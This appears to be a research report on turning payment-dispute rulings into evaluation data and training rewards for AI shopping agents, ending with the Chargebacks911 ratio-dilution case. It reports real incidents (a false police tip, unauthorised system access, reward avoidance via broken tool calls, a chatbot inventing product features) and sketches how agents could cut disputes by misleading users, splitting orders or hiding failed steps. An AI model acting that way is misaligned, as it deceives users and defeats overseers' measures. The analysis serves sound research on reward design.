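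Under the same formula, whether a card dispute goes to arbitration also depends on the amount. Suppose arbitration costs the two banks a fixed $600 between them and settling is free. A $3,000 dispute goes to arbitration if the gap exceeds 600 ÷ 3,000, or 20 points, so the close case above would continue and the clear one would settle. For the $80 lamp, the gap would have to exceed 750 points, which is impossible. Arbitration rulings would therefore cover almost no cheap purchases, even if agents made most of their mistakes there.

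#### The 50% prediction

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction is that plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that reach judgment if both sides have the same amount at stake. As the two sides get better at predicting the outcome, they disagree only about cases very close to the standard. Roughly equal numbers of these fall on each side, whatever the standard is and however most defendants behave. If the prediction were exactly right, a careful operator and a careless one would each lose half of their judged disputes, and no one could use their win rates to compare their conduct.

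Later work has weakened the prediction. In 2016, Lee and Klerman proved that the 50% result follows from the model's assumptions, but only in the limit where both sides predict perfectly, every case settles, and there are no trials to count. Priest and Klein thought that real courts were close to this limit because only about 1% of US cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges end many cases without a trial, by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at around two-thirds, and in other countries it is often 20% or lower.

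The prediction also depends on what each side knows. In 1996, Steven Shavell proved that any win rate is possible when one side has private information. Suppose only the defendant knows whether it is at fault. Defendants at fault tend to accept settlement offers, while those not at fault refuse them, so plaintiffs win a smaller share of the cases that go to trial than they would if every case did.

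Joel Waldfogel found in 1995 that plaintiffs won close to half of trials where few cases went to trial, but that win rates varied widely where trials were common. Most studies find win rates other than 50%. Win rates therefore provide some information about conduct, contrary to what Priest and Klein believed, but interpreting them requires knowing how cases were selected.

#### Who settles the bad cases

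The idea that judged cases are unusual has held up much better than the 50% prediction. The most useful evidence is Studdert and Mello's study of medical malpractice, which Klerman and Lee describe. Experts read the files of settled and tried claims and assessed whether the doctor had made an error. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that involved no error.

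Suppose there are 1,000 claims with an error and 1,000 without one. The trials would include 100 claims with an error and 230 without one. Errors would make up half of the claims but only 30% of the trials, so someone who read only the trial records would think the doctors were better than they were.

An AI agent's operator is in a similar position to the doctor, because it has the agent's log and usually knows whether the agent made a mistake. It can quietly refund users in the cases it would lose and fight those it would win, so its record of rulings could look good even if its agent is careless. The operator also has more at stake than the user if each ruling counts towards a limit or a public error rate.

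Selection does not always favour the defendant, though. Klerman studied private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, when judges began taking jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the unsettled cases and 37% in the settled ones. He and two colleagues also studied lawsuits in New York City and found almost no selection by claim value. A correction based on malpractice claims could therefore make the error worse in another system.

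### How predictable are judgments?

If the facts on file largely determined each ruling, an analyst could estimate how the settled disputes would have been decided. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is possible. They sampled 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 US states. The cases contained 835,190 filings and court orders.

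A language model extracted facts from each document, such as the parties, the type of claim and the evidence. The researchers combined these with the results of similar earlier cases and the records of the judges and law firms. They trained a forecasting model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. At each new filing, the model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the documents filed by then.

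Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases in the full sample, won 22% and settled 34%. The model's forecasts were correct 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test data. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one forecast in twenty was above that threshold.

These figures measure how well a model can predict courts, not how often courts are right. A court could be predictably wrong, for example by always believing one kind of party, and an unpredictable judgment could be correct because it rested on testimony that was not in the file.

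More information helped mainly in the easy cases. Adding information about the facts, similar cases, judges and law firms raised forecast accuracy from 58% to 61% overall and made no difference in the hardest group. Forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on. For AI agents, this suggests that an analyst could fill in missing results of clear disputes with some confidence, but would be close to guessing in the difficult ones. An agent's log may be more complete than a court file, so the limit on accuracy could be higher, but nobody has shown that it is.

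The study also found that settlement was most common in cases of middling difficulty, while clear cases often ended in a court decision, which Priest and Klein's model does not predict. Lera and colleagues suggest that clear cases reach a decision because many defendants with no chance of winning never respond. Part of the pattern comes from how they measured difficulty, since nearly certain forecasts are usually of a win or a loss rather than a settlement. But if their explanation is right, a set of rulings contains many uncontested cases as well as close ones.

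Another risk is miscounting settlements. When two sides settle, the court record may show only a dismissal. Lera and colleagues had to count such cases as losses for the plaintiff, even though the defendant may have paid. Dispute data on agents could contain the same mistake if an operator refunds a user and the user withdraws the complaint. The record would then show a failed complaint when the agent had made an error that its operator admitted. The study also leaves out every dispute resolved before a lawsuit was filed.

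### Harms with nobody to complain

Some harmful actions have no obvious claimant. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never reached them.

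Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. But a more convincing tip could have wasted police time or given a grieving family false hope. Neither the police nor the family had bought anything from Anthropic, so they would have had no payment to dispute, and they might never have learned that the tip came from an AI model.

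Ordinary commerce has similar gaps. An agent that writes fake reviews for a lamp shop takes a few sales from each competitor, and none of them loses enough to investigate. When an agent evades a limit on concert ticket purchases, its user is satisfied and the venue is paid, but the fans who miss out cannot tell why. A dispute system that accepts complaints only from the buyer and seller in a transaction would find no fault with either agent.

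Developers can find some of these cases in their own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which Anthropic discovered after finding more transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Searching logs does not depend on a victim coming forward, but the developer chooses what to look for and what to publish.

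### What the data can correct

Some of these problems have a solution within the dispute data, while others need evidence from elsewhere.

| Problem | What the dispute data can do | What outside evidence can add |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Scale up recent counts using past delays | Early checks on new kinds of purchase |
| Silence | Compare agents whose users complain at similar rates | Checks on undisputed purchases |
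| Wrong rulings | Reveal similar cases with different results | Expert review of judged cases |
| Blocked purchases | Set upper and lower limits on the harm | Results from a random sample that the operator allows |
| Selection | Show how settled and judged disputes differ in amount or type | Expert review of both, as in the malpractice study |
| No claimant | Nothing | Agents' logs and reports from third parties |

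Delay is the easiest to correct for because the missing labels eventually arrive, and an analyst can then check the estimate. Labels that users never create are harder to correct for. In the example of a million purchases, an analyst would see 3,490 disputes, 1,996 of them upheld. Those two counts depend on five unknown rates: the share of purchases that are harmful, the rates at which users dispute harmful and harmless purchases, and the rates at which adjudicators uphold each of those two kinds of dispute.

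Many combinations of harm rate and dispute rate produce the same counts. If 2% of purchases were harmful instead of 0.5%, but users disputed only 7.5% of them instead of 30%, there would still be 1,500 disputes over harmful purchases. If users also disputed the same 1,990 harmless purchases as before, the record would be identical, even though the agents had made four times as many harmful purchases. Collecting more disputes of the same kind would not show which pair of rates was correct.

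Comparisons between agents are more reliable if an operator assigns users to them at random, because the two groups should then be equally willing to complain. In the example, an agent that did twice as much harm would have 3,192 upheld disputes instead of 1,996. That is only 60% more, so the comparison would identify the worse agent but understate the difference. The comparison would fail if one agent also made it harder to complain.

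Better prediction cannot replace evidence of harm that nobody reported. At one of Ant International's businesses, Han and colleagues first trained a model on payment histories without labels, then used 76 labelled examples of fraud or chargebacks. When limited to flagging 0.5% of all payments, it caught 28% of the risky ones. A model that skipped the first stage caught 10%, even with all 732 labelled examples. The first stage greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but the researchers judged both models by recorded fraud and chargebacks, so a payment that harmed someone who never reported it counted as safe.

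An analyst who knows the true rate of harm can use it to correct labels. Tittelfitz assumes that a company knows its true fraud rate, from expert checks of a sample or from past experience, and uses it to decide how many "legitimate" labels to change to "fraud". He proved that changing the labels of the cases the detector scores as most suspicious makes the detector look better than it is, because its own mistakes enter the labels used to evaluate it. He had more success when smaller models, each trained on a separate part of the data, voted on which labels to change.

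His method assumes that every error is a missed fraud. Adjudicators also make the opposite error, as in the 796 harmless purchases with an upheld dispute, so an analyst would need a second estimate of how often they wrongly side with users. Measuring the total harm would still require examining undisputed purchases, for instance through random audits, which in the example would find about 35 harmful purchases in every 10,000.

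## Turning rulings into a training reward

Even when a ruling is correct, the developer must match it to a record of what the agent did and turn it into a number before using it to train the agent. There appears to be no published account of a developer training an AI agent on payment disputes. Microsoft and Ant International have trained fraud detectors on chargebacks, but those detectors score payments rather than make purchases. The available evidence therefore comes from experiments with other kinds of feedback, such as emoji reactions, return visits and simulated users.

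### From a booking to a model update

Suppose the agent books the $390 non-refundable flight and the user wins a claim against its operator. To learn from that ruling, the developer first needs a log of the run. The log should contain the user's instruction, the web pages the agent saw, each action it took and the model version.

The pages matter because a merchant's website may be at fault. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, describes an agent that had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's rate page didn't mention tax, so the agent couldn't tell whether the stay fit the budget. The agent's log was the only record of the terms the page displayed when it decided. Without that log, an adjudicator might blame the agent for an incomplete page, and the developer would then train the model on the adjudicator's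 mistake.

The developer also has to wait, since chargebacks can take 120 days to arrive. A lost dispute can count against the agent as soon as the ruling comes in, but an undisputed purchase can't count as good until the dispute window closes. If the developer trained on each result as it arrived, the first batches would consist mostly of failures. It can avoid this by waiting until the window has closed for all of a given week's purchases before training on any of them.

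The developer should first discard rulings that do not depend on the agent's conduct, such as those where one side lost because it missed a deadline. For each remaining ruling, the developer then works out which steps in the run caused the problem and converts the ruling into a reward. The simplest reward is the usual score for completing the task, minus a penalty if the user won the dispute.

By then the model has probably changed. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. At that rate, a developer would release 576 versions in 120 days.

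Cursor tries to train each version on responses to that same version, because the basic update formula assumes that the model being trained chose the action. If an older model chose it, the developer can multiply the update by a correction:

w = p_now(a | s) ÷ p_then(a | s)

For a whole run, w is the product of these ratios across all steps. If the new model is 10% more likely to take each of 50 steps, w is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so one old run would count as much as 117 new ones. Developers usually limit the ratios to keep training stable, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but a limited ratio no longer fully corrects for the difference between the models.

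A developer can avoid this problem by reusing the situation instead of the old action. The developer gives the current model the same instruction and saved web pages, then scores what it does.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a harmful shortcut, such as skipping the check of a fare's refund terms, gains the agent an extra reward g. Users dispute the resulting harm with probability q, adjudicators uphold those disputes with probability u, and each upheld dispute costs the agent a penalty P. On average, the shortcut is worth:

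g − quP

Training discourages the shortcut only if this is negative, which requires:

P > g ÷ (qu)

With q = 0.3 and u = 0.8, as in the example of a million purchases, the penalty for a shortcut worth $10 must exceed $10 ÷ 0.24, or about $42, to make the shortcut unprofitable. Taking back only the $10 after each upheld dispute would cost the agent an average of $2.40 per shortcut and leave it $7.60 ahead. The model does not have to understand the penalty for it to discourage shortcuts.

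But the agent can also raise its reward by making disputes rarer or harder to win. With a penalty of $50, the shortcut's average value changes as follows:

| Change in the agent's conduct | q | u | Average value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.8 | −$2 |
| Fewer users dispute the harm | 0.2 | 0.8 | +$2 |
| Fewer disputes succeed | 0.3 | 0.6 | +$1 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.6 | +$4 |

Lowering q by one percentage point is worth 40 cents to the agent, and lowering u by one point is worth 15 cents. Doubling the penalty would double both amounts, so a larger penalty discourages the shortcut but also increases the reward for concealing it. The formula rewards lowering q both in ways that help the user, such as offering a prompt refund, and in ways that only make it harder to complain. Cursor saw a version of this problem when Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool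 calls that the company left out of its training data.

A larger penalty also reduces the average reward for honest work, because adjudicators wrongly uphold some disputes. At the rates in the example of a million purchases, a $42 penalty would cost the agent an average of 3.4 cents per harmless purchase. If the agent earned only 2 cents for completing one, training would teach it to stop buying.

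Rare penalties are also harder to learn from. A $417 penalty on 2.4% of harmful acts has the same average effect as a $42 penalty on 24% of them. But the rarer penalty makes results vary so much more from one act to the next that a developer would need about 13 times as many examples to estimate the average with the same precision.

### Finding the step that caused the harm

The basic update applies the same reward to every step in a run. If a 40-step run contains one mistake and ends in a lost dispute, training makes all 40 steps less likely, including the 39 sound ones. This partly averages out over many runs, because sound steps also appear in successful runs, but a developer with few rulings cannot rely on that.

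Failure attribution means finding the step that caused a task to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests three ways for a language model to search the log of a failed multi-agent task. The model can read the whole log at once, check one step at a time until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of what remains of the log contains the mistake. For a log of 64 steps, halving takes six decisions, while checking each step could take 64.

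The answer also depends on what counts as the cause. Suppose the flight booking went like this:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the request for a refundable flight under $400 |
| 2 | Left "refundable" out of its summary of the request |
| 3 | Chose a non-refundable fare at $390 |
| 4 | Paid |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest point at which every possible continuation fails. In this run that is the payment, because until then the agent could have reread the request and chosen another fare. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses a counterfactual test, which a step passes if a different action there would have prevented the failure. Steps 2, 3 and 4 all pass.

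The choice affects what the agent learns. Penalizing the payment encourages a final check, which would also catch other mistakes. Penalizing the summary encourages the agent to record the request properly but may not teach it to make that final check. An adjudicator could help by stating which action broke the user's instructions.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a reason to find the right step to reward or penalize. Agents trained only on final results improved when they had enough extra turns to recover from errors, but their individual actions did not consistently get better and sometimes got worse. This is a serious weakness in an agent that buys things, because it may be unable to recover after paying for a non-refundable ticket. Accurate feedback on each step substantially reduced the problem in FrozenLake, a simple game about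 crossing ice without falling into a hole, but such feedback is rarely available for realistic tasks.

A model can also produce feedback on its own steps. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the agent's model reviewed completed runs whose results it knew and estimated how much progress each step had made. Training on these estimates as well as the results raised success rates in a simulated online shop, a household task and a puzzle game. In a dispute, the model would decide which of its own actions were to blame, so the developer should have someone else check a sample of its judgments.

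### Four uses for the same ruling

A developer can use rulings as a direct penalty, to train a reward model, to filter training examples, or as a test that it never trains on. The requirements differ widely:

| Use | Volume | Speed | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct penalty | Large batches of runs, with enough disputes in each | Hours or days, while the model is still similar | Full log and, ideally, the faulty step |
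| Reward model | Tens of thousands of rulings | Months, if the rules and types of purchase stay the same | What the agent knew and did, the result and the reasons |
| Filter | Any number, since each ruling can remove one example | Months | The result and the run it belongs to |
| Held-out test | Around 1,000 carefully checked cases | Months or years, if the rules still apply | Enough saved information to recreate the situation |

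The volumes are rough estimates based on the experiments below. Payment disputes are hardest to use as a direct penalty because that requires many rulings, delivered quickly.

### Direct penalties from single pieces of feedback

Some companies already use their users' behaviour as a training reward, but they have far more of it than a dispute system has rulings. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that recommends videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese app with 400 million daily users, and learns from what they watch. Time spent in the app rose by 0.47% on its main version and 0.74% on a lighter one. Kuaishou had also redesigned the model, so the feedback may account for only part of the increase. Jackson and colleagues report that after Cursor, an AI code editor, trained its model on user behaviour, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

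A user normally disputes a purchase only once, and the developer cannot ask for a ruling on other things the agent might have done. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a similar limit in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*. They gave a small AI model a series of 1,800 research tasks or 2,000 office tasks. After each task, a simulated user returned one score and a written comment.

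The simplest method trained the model on its single run and score. In a second method, the model retried each task seven times from a saved copy, without asking the user again. The original, untrained model turned the user's feedback into a list of criteria and scored the extra attempts against it, and training used those scores.

| Method | Gain during the research tasks | Gain during the office tasks | Score on new research tasks | Score on new office tasks |
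|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| One run per task | +5.6 | −0.4 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Seven extra runs per task | +10.7 | +4.5 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

So one judgment can support several attempts. Tan and colleagues also proved that choosing among extra attempts is sure to help if the average gain from having more attempts to choose from is more than twice the largest scoring error, after allowing for any bias that affects all scores equally. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and are wrong by at most 0.05, the guarantee holds when the best of seven attempts beats a single attempt by more than 0.10 on average.

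In a shorter test on the research tasks, the method still did better than no training when 80% of the feedback was misleading. That is encouraging for a system with unreliable rulings, but the simulated user scored every task immediately, whereas only 3,490 of the million purchases in the example lead to a dispute. The extra attempts also require a copy of the original situation. A developer can easily copy a folder of spreadsheets, but repeating a flight booking would require a copy of every page and fare the agent might have looked at.

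### A reward model trained on rulings

A reward model could learn from old rulings and then score new runs at once. The closest large experiment used emoji. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied Meta's chatbot, where users can add a heart to a reply and do so about 0.1% of the time. They collected 1 million replies, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive one. Training minimised this quantity across the examples:

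loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the user added a heart and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of a heart. With disputes, y could be 1 if the user won. Upheld disputes would be about as rare as hearts. At the earlier example's rate of 0.2% of purchases, collecting 100,000 upheld disputes would take about 50 million purchases.

Collecting extra examples of a rare event also inflates its predicted probability. Hearts made up 10% of the training examples but only 0.1% of real reactions, so a prediction of 50% would correspond to a real chance of about 0.9%. This does not affect the ranking of replies, but a developer that multiplied the predicted chance of a lost dispute by a penalty in dollars would have to correct for it.

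The reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across 10 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between its average score and the change in the real heart rate was 0.95. The researchers then trained a chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They tested three versions on real users, with at least 1 million prompts each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
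|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart to a friendly farewell, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones. A ruling on whether a ticket was refundable has a firmer factual basis than a heart. But a reward model trained on rulings could still pick up misleading patterns. If users rarely bother to dispute cheap purchases, for example, the model might give high scores to any purchase under $20.

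In *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction*, Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2020) built something much closer to a reward model of rulings, although nobody used it to train an agent. They trained a program on 72,023 arbitrated eBay disputes from 2010 to 2019 to predict whether the buyer or the seller won. Given one case won by each side, the program ranked them correctly 94% of the time.

However, its most useful clue was which party had first escalated the dispute. It also relied on the seller's country, rating and account details. These clues help predict an arbitrator's decision but would make a poor reward. Nobody escalates an undisputed purchase, so the strongest clue would be missing from most of the runs the developer wants to score. An agent working for a highly rated seller could also score well regardless of what the agent did.

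A reward model for agents should therefore use only what the agent knew and did before the complaint. That would probably make its predictions less accurate. Given only transaction details such as the price, the eBay program ranked pairs correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent's log would contain much more useful information than that, but nobody has measured how much it would help.

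The program's accuracy also fell in harder cases, from 96% in disputes with no appeal to 88% with one appeal and 80% with two. Arbitrators had reversed the first decision in many appealed cases, so a reward model trained on first decisions would learn some that were later overturned.

Developers can avoid some of these errors by using the reasons for a ruling. In one eBay case, a buyer who had paid $142.99 for a phone claimed that the box arrived empty. The arbitrator ruled for the seller because the buyer had eight open cases about empty boxes, all for similar items. A reward based only on the result would reinforce whatever the seller had done. The explanation shows that the ruling depended on the buyer's history, so the developer could leave the case out of the training data.

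Developers do not have to build the whole reward from rulings. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that a person has written and add a learned correction:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

The method compares pairs of runs to correct the written reward. Where that reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero. Otherwise, it tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. In simulated tests prone to reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

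The flight agent might already earn a reward for completing a booking within budget. A developer could compare disputed bookings with similar ones that passed an audit, then lower the reward for paying without checking the refund terms. The developer would need the rulings only to find where the existing reward was too high.

### Filtering training examples

Developers also train models to imitate selected examples, and rulings could help them choose which ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta chose examples using user reactions while developing 15 versions of a chatbot. For each message, the team chose one model to write several replies. A reward model scored them, and the best reply became a training example if its score was high enough. The team tried to predict several reactions but used only two for selection: whether the user would continue the conversation and whether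 they would give a thumbs up. The team considered it an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

A filter does less damage than a penalty when a ruling is wrong. A wrongly upheld dispute removes one good example but does not push the model away from what the agent did. A filter also helps less than a penalty. In the example of a million purchases, removing all 1,996 with an upheld dispute would reduce the share of harmful purchases only from 0.5% to 0.38%. The model would still learn to imitate the 3,800 harmful purchases that remained. A reward model could find more of them by scoring the undisputed purchases too.

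### Early signs of a late result

Users often react to a bad purchase long before anyone rules on it. They may cancel within the hour, ask the agent about the refund terms or write to the merchant. A developer could train the agent on these reactions while waiting for the ruling.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Ash, a mental health chatbot. The delayed result was whether a user came back on a later day. They trained a model to predict 39 measures of user behaviour, such as expressing appreciation, complaining or returning within a few days. They then simulated conversations based on 1,500 real ones, repeatedly choosing the best of four possible replies according to different combinations of these predictions.

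| What the choice of reply was based on | Change in predicted return rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predicted returns only | +0.78 |
| 17 measures weighted by their link with returns | +1.41 |
| User agreement only | +1.47 |
| 26 measures with weights chosen by hand | +1.54 |

Predictions of whether users would return were a weak guide because they barely differed from one reply to another. Choosing replies that users would agree with worked almost as well as combining 26 measures, but users then wrote shorter messages and disclosed less, a problem the combination mostly avoided. In a three-week test with about 6,700 real users in each group, a chatbot trained on the combination raised the share who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points over the existing chatbot, and the share who returned after a week by 2.60 points. No other combination was tested on real users, so the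 comparison between combinations rests on simulation.

The training method also mattered. Using the same 26 measures as a reward in reinforcement learning increased the chatbot's average reply from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance. That is a reason to try a new signal first as a filter, which can only choose among replies the model already produces.

For a shopping agent, the most tempting early signal is the user's satisfaction at checkout, but it can be badly misleading. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop where a chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer could not. It scored each outcome by its real value to the customer: −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

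When the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the real value fell below zero. In one case it claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. When the simulated customers instead gave their ratings after learning more about what they had bought, satisfaction and real value both rose.

This is the best argument for accepting the delay in disputes. A user may be happy with a flight booking when they rate it at checkout, but by the time they have asked for a refund, they know what the ticket was worth. Liang and colleagues avoided a real delay by having a language model simulate the result of each purchase. The simulation did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot could not improve its rating by exaggerating. A developer could similarly simulate a cancelled trip and ask an adjudicator to rule on it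 within minutes, then use real rulings to check whether the simulated ones were realistic.

### Rulings as a test

A developer can also keep some rulings out of training and use them only to evaluate new models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) does this with 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. The study describes each case by 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether there was a delay. It then compares the weight that the court and each of 10 AI models appeared to give those features. A score of 1 means a model's weights were in the same proportions as the court's, and 0 means the two sets were unrelated.

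The scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84 and did not follow the models' prices or general test results. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will weigh the facts of a dispute as an adjudicator would. But the features explained only part of the court's own decisions, so a low-scoring model may have been responding to something the features omitted.

An agent's test would recreate the situations behind past disputes and check whether the agent repeated the mistakes. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error on its failure rate would be at most about 3 percentage points. Experts could check that many rulings, and year-old cases would still work if the rules had not changed. The developer would need to include some undisputed purchases too, or an agent could pass by refusing to buy anything. The developer should also limit how often it runs the test, because if it tries 100 versions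 and releases the one with the best score, that score will partly reflect luck.

### Court decisions and precedents

Legal scholars have suggested using court decisions to guide AI models more generally. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a judge's precedents with a model's training data, since both are past examples that shape the response to a new case. When several rules fit the same precedents, a judge chooses between them by considering things like fairness and policy. The judge's reasons help later judges apply the decision.

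Rulings on AI agents would leave the same kind of gap. If a user wins the dispute over the non-refundable flight, the result fits both "follow the user's stated conditions" and "never buy a non-refundable ticket". An agent that learned the second rule would fail a user who wanted the cheapest fare. The adjudicator's reasons could rule out the second rule, and so could another case in which a user asked for the cheapest fare and lost a similar claim.

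*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys ways to align AI using the content of the law, its methods of interpretation and its institutions. It argues that legal rules have a legitimacy that company policies lack, because legal rules ideally come from public and accountable processes. That argument supports learning from published court decisions more than from chargebacks, which banks decide under private rules and sometimes concede because a case is too small to fight.

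Precedents can guide a model without changing its parameters. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes building collections of cases for this purpose. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) directly compares decisions based on written rules with decisions based on relevant past cases. Both people and language models moderated content or rated its toxicity by the standards of five communities.

A shopping agent could use past rulings in the same way. Before paying for the flight, it would search for similar disputes and find the one about the missing refund condition. It could do this as soon as the first ruling was published, without thousands of examples or a new version of the model. If an appeal overturned the ruling, the operator could delete it from the collection. A developer that had trained a model on the ruling might have to retrain the model to remove its influence.

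## How merchants and AI agents can lower disputes without behaving better

Fewer disputes count as better conduct in both dispute ratios and rewards built from rulings. But measured disputes can also fall because of leakage, which is the influence a judged party has over the label used to judge it. A merchant can change how many buyers complain, how many transactions the network divides the complaints by, which business the complaints count against, or what evidence the bank sees. AI agents and their operators could do the same.

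| What changes | Card case | Likely form in AI agents | Evidence in AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | Merchants refund buyers before a formal dispute | The agent misleads users, or avoids those likely to complain | Models misled simulated users, but avoidance is only a prediction |
| Total transactions | Small charges to prepaid cards | The agent splits one order into several | None |
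| Identity | One product sold through hundreds of merchant accounts | The operator registers the agent again under a new name | None |
| Evidence | Screenshots of web pages that buyers never saw | The agent hides a failed step or invents facts | Observed in simulations |

### The Chargebacks911 case

In April 2023, the FTC and Florida's attorney general sued Chargebacks911, a Florida company that contests chargebacks for merchants, and its founders, Gary Cardone and Monica Eaton. The complaint alleged diluted chargeback ratios and misleading evidence, and described clients that used many merchant accounts. The defendants settled later that year without admitting guilt, so no court tested the allegations, though many include quotes from the company's own emails and manuals.

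Many of Chargebacks911's clients sold skin creams and diet supplements through free trials that became paid subscriptions unless the customer cancelled. The FTC had separately sued three of the largest, Apex Capital, F9 Advertising and AH Media, and their customers reported being charged for subscriptions they knew nothing about. Chargebacks911 contested more than 165,000 chargebacks for these three clients and a related company between 2016 and 2019.

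### Diluting the ratio

From 2013 to 2019, Chargebacks911 sold a service called Value-Added Promotions. The FTC alleged that the company used prepaid gift cards to run small charges, such as $1.95, through a client's merchant account. It linked each charge to a person on the client's list of current or prospective customers. That person received an email offering a promotional credit, which they could claim by phone. Few people called, but every charge counted as a transaction. A company manual gave the purpose as "to reduce or dilute the chargeback ratio".

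A merchant can work out how many extra transactions it needs:

extra transactions = events ÷ target ratio − current transactions

The lamp merchant in the earlier example had 1,600 fraud reports and disputes in 100,000 transactions, a ratio of 1.6%. To get below Visa's 1.5% limit, it needs:

1,600 ÷ 0.015 − 100,000 = 6,667 extra transactions, rounded up

That would be enough to leave Visa's programme, even with 1,600 events. In May 2016, Cardone told a client, based on a similar calculation, that it needed 6,775 of the small transactions to reach a target of 2.75%.

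Chargebacks911 typically charged $1 to $2 per transaction, so the lamp merchant would pay between $6,667 and $13,334 to avoid a Visa fee of $12,800. It would save little or lose money on the fee alone, but a merchant may pay much more to keep its account open. More than 30 merchants used the service, which ran over four million transactions and brought in more than $6 million.

Small fake charges lower the dispute ratio because networks count a $1.95 charge the same as the sale of an $80 lamp. If the ratio were based on value, 6,667 charges of $1.95 would add only about $13,000 to the merchant's $8 million of sales and barely change the ratio. The merchant would need more than $533,000 of fake sales to get below 1.5%. It could still create those sales by buying from itself, but it would have to tie up far more money and pay processing fees on all of it.

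An agent could lower its dispute ratio without fake purchases by splitting orders into several payments. Suppose agents place 100,000 orders and 1,600 of them lead to a dispute, a ratio of 1.6%. If the agents split 6,667 of the orders, or one in 15, into two payments each, and nobody disputes both halves of an order, the ratio falls just below 1.5%. Each payment would still be for something a user wanted. No published report describes an agent doing this. A network could prevent it by counting each instruction from a user as one transaction, however many payments the agent makes.

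### Switching accounts

Diluting chargebacks with fake transactions is too expensive for the worst merchants. AH Media's US accounts had a combined chargeback rate of more than 6% over two years, when Visa's limit was 100 chargebacks and a 0.9% rate. A merchant with 10,000 sales a month and a 6% rate has 600 chargebacks, so it would need about 56,700 fake transactions a month to get below 0.9%.

The merchant can avoid the limit more cheaply by dividing its sales equally among seven accounts. Each account then has about 86 chargebacks, below the minimum of 100, although its chargeback rate is still 6%. This works only if the network doesn't link the accounts.

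The FTC alleged that the three clients had used accounts on a much larger scale than this:

| Client | Merchant accounts | Companies that registered them |
|---|---|---|
| Apex Capital | Nearly 300 | More than 30 |
| F9 Advertising | More than 220 | More than 40 |
| AH Media and a related company | More than 400 | Nearly 100 |

AH Media sold a single skin cream through more than 150 accounts. According to the FTC, fraudulent merchants use many accounts partly to replace those that acquirers close. Registering the accounts through different companies also makes it harder for acquirers to recognise a merchant they have banned. The complaint did not allege that Chargebacks911 set up these accounts, only that the accounts should have alerted Chargebacks911 to misconduct.

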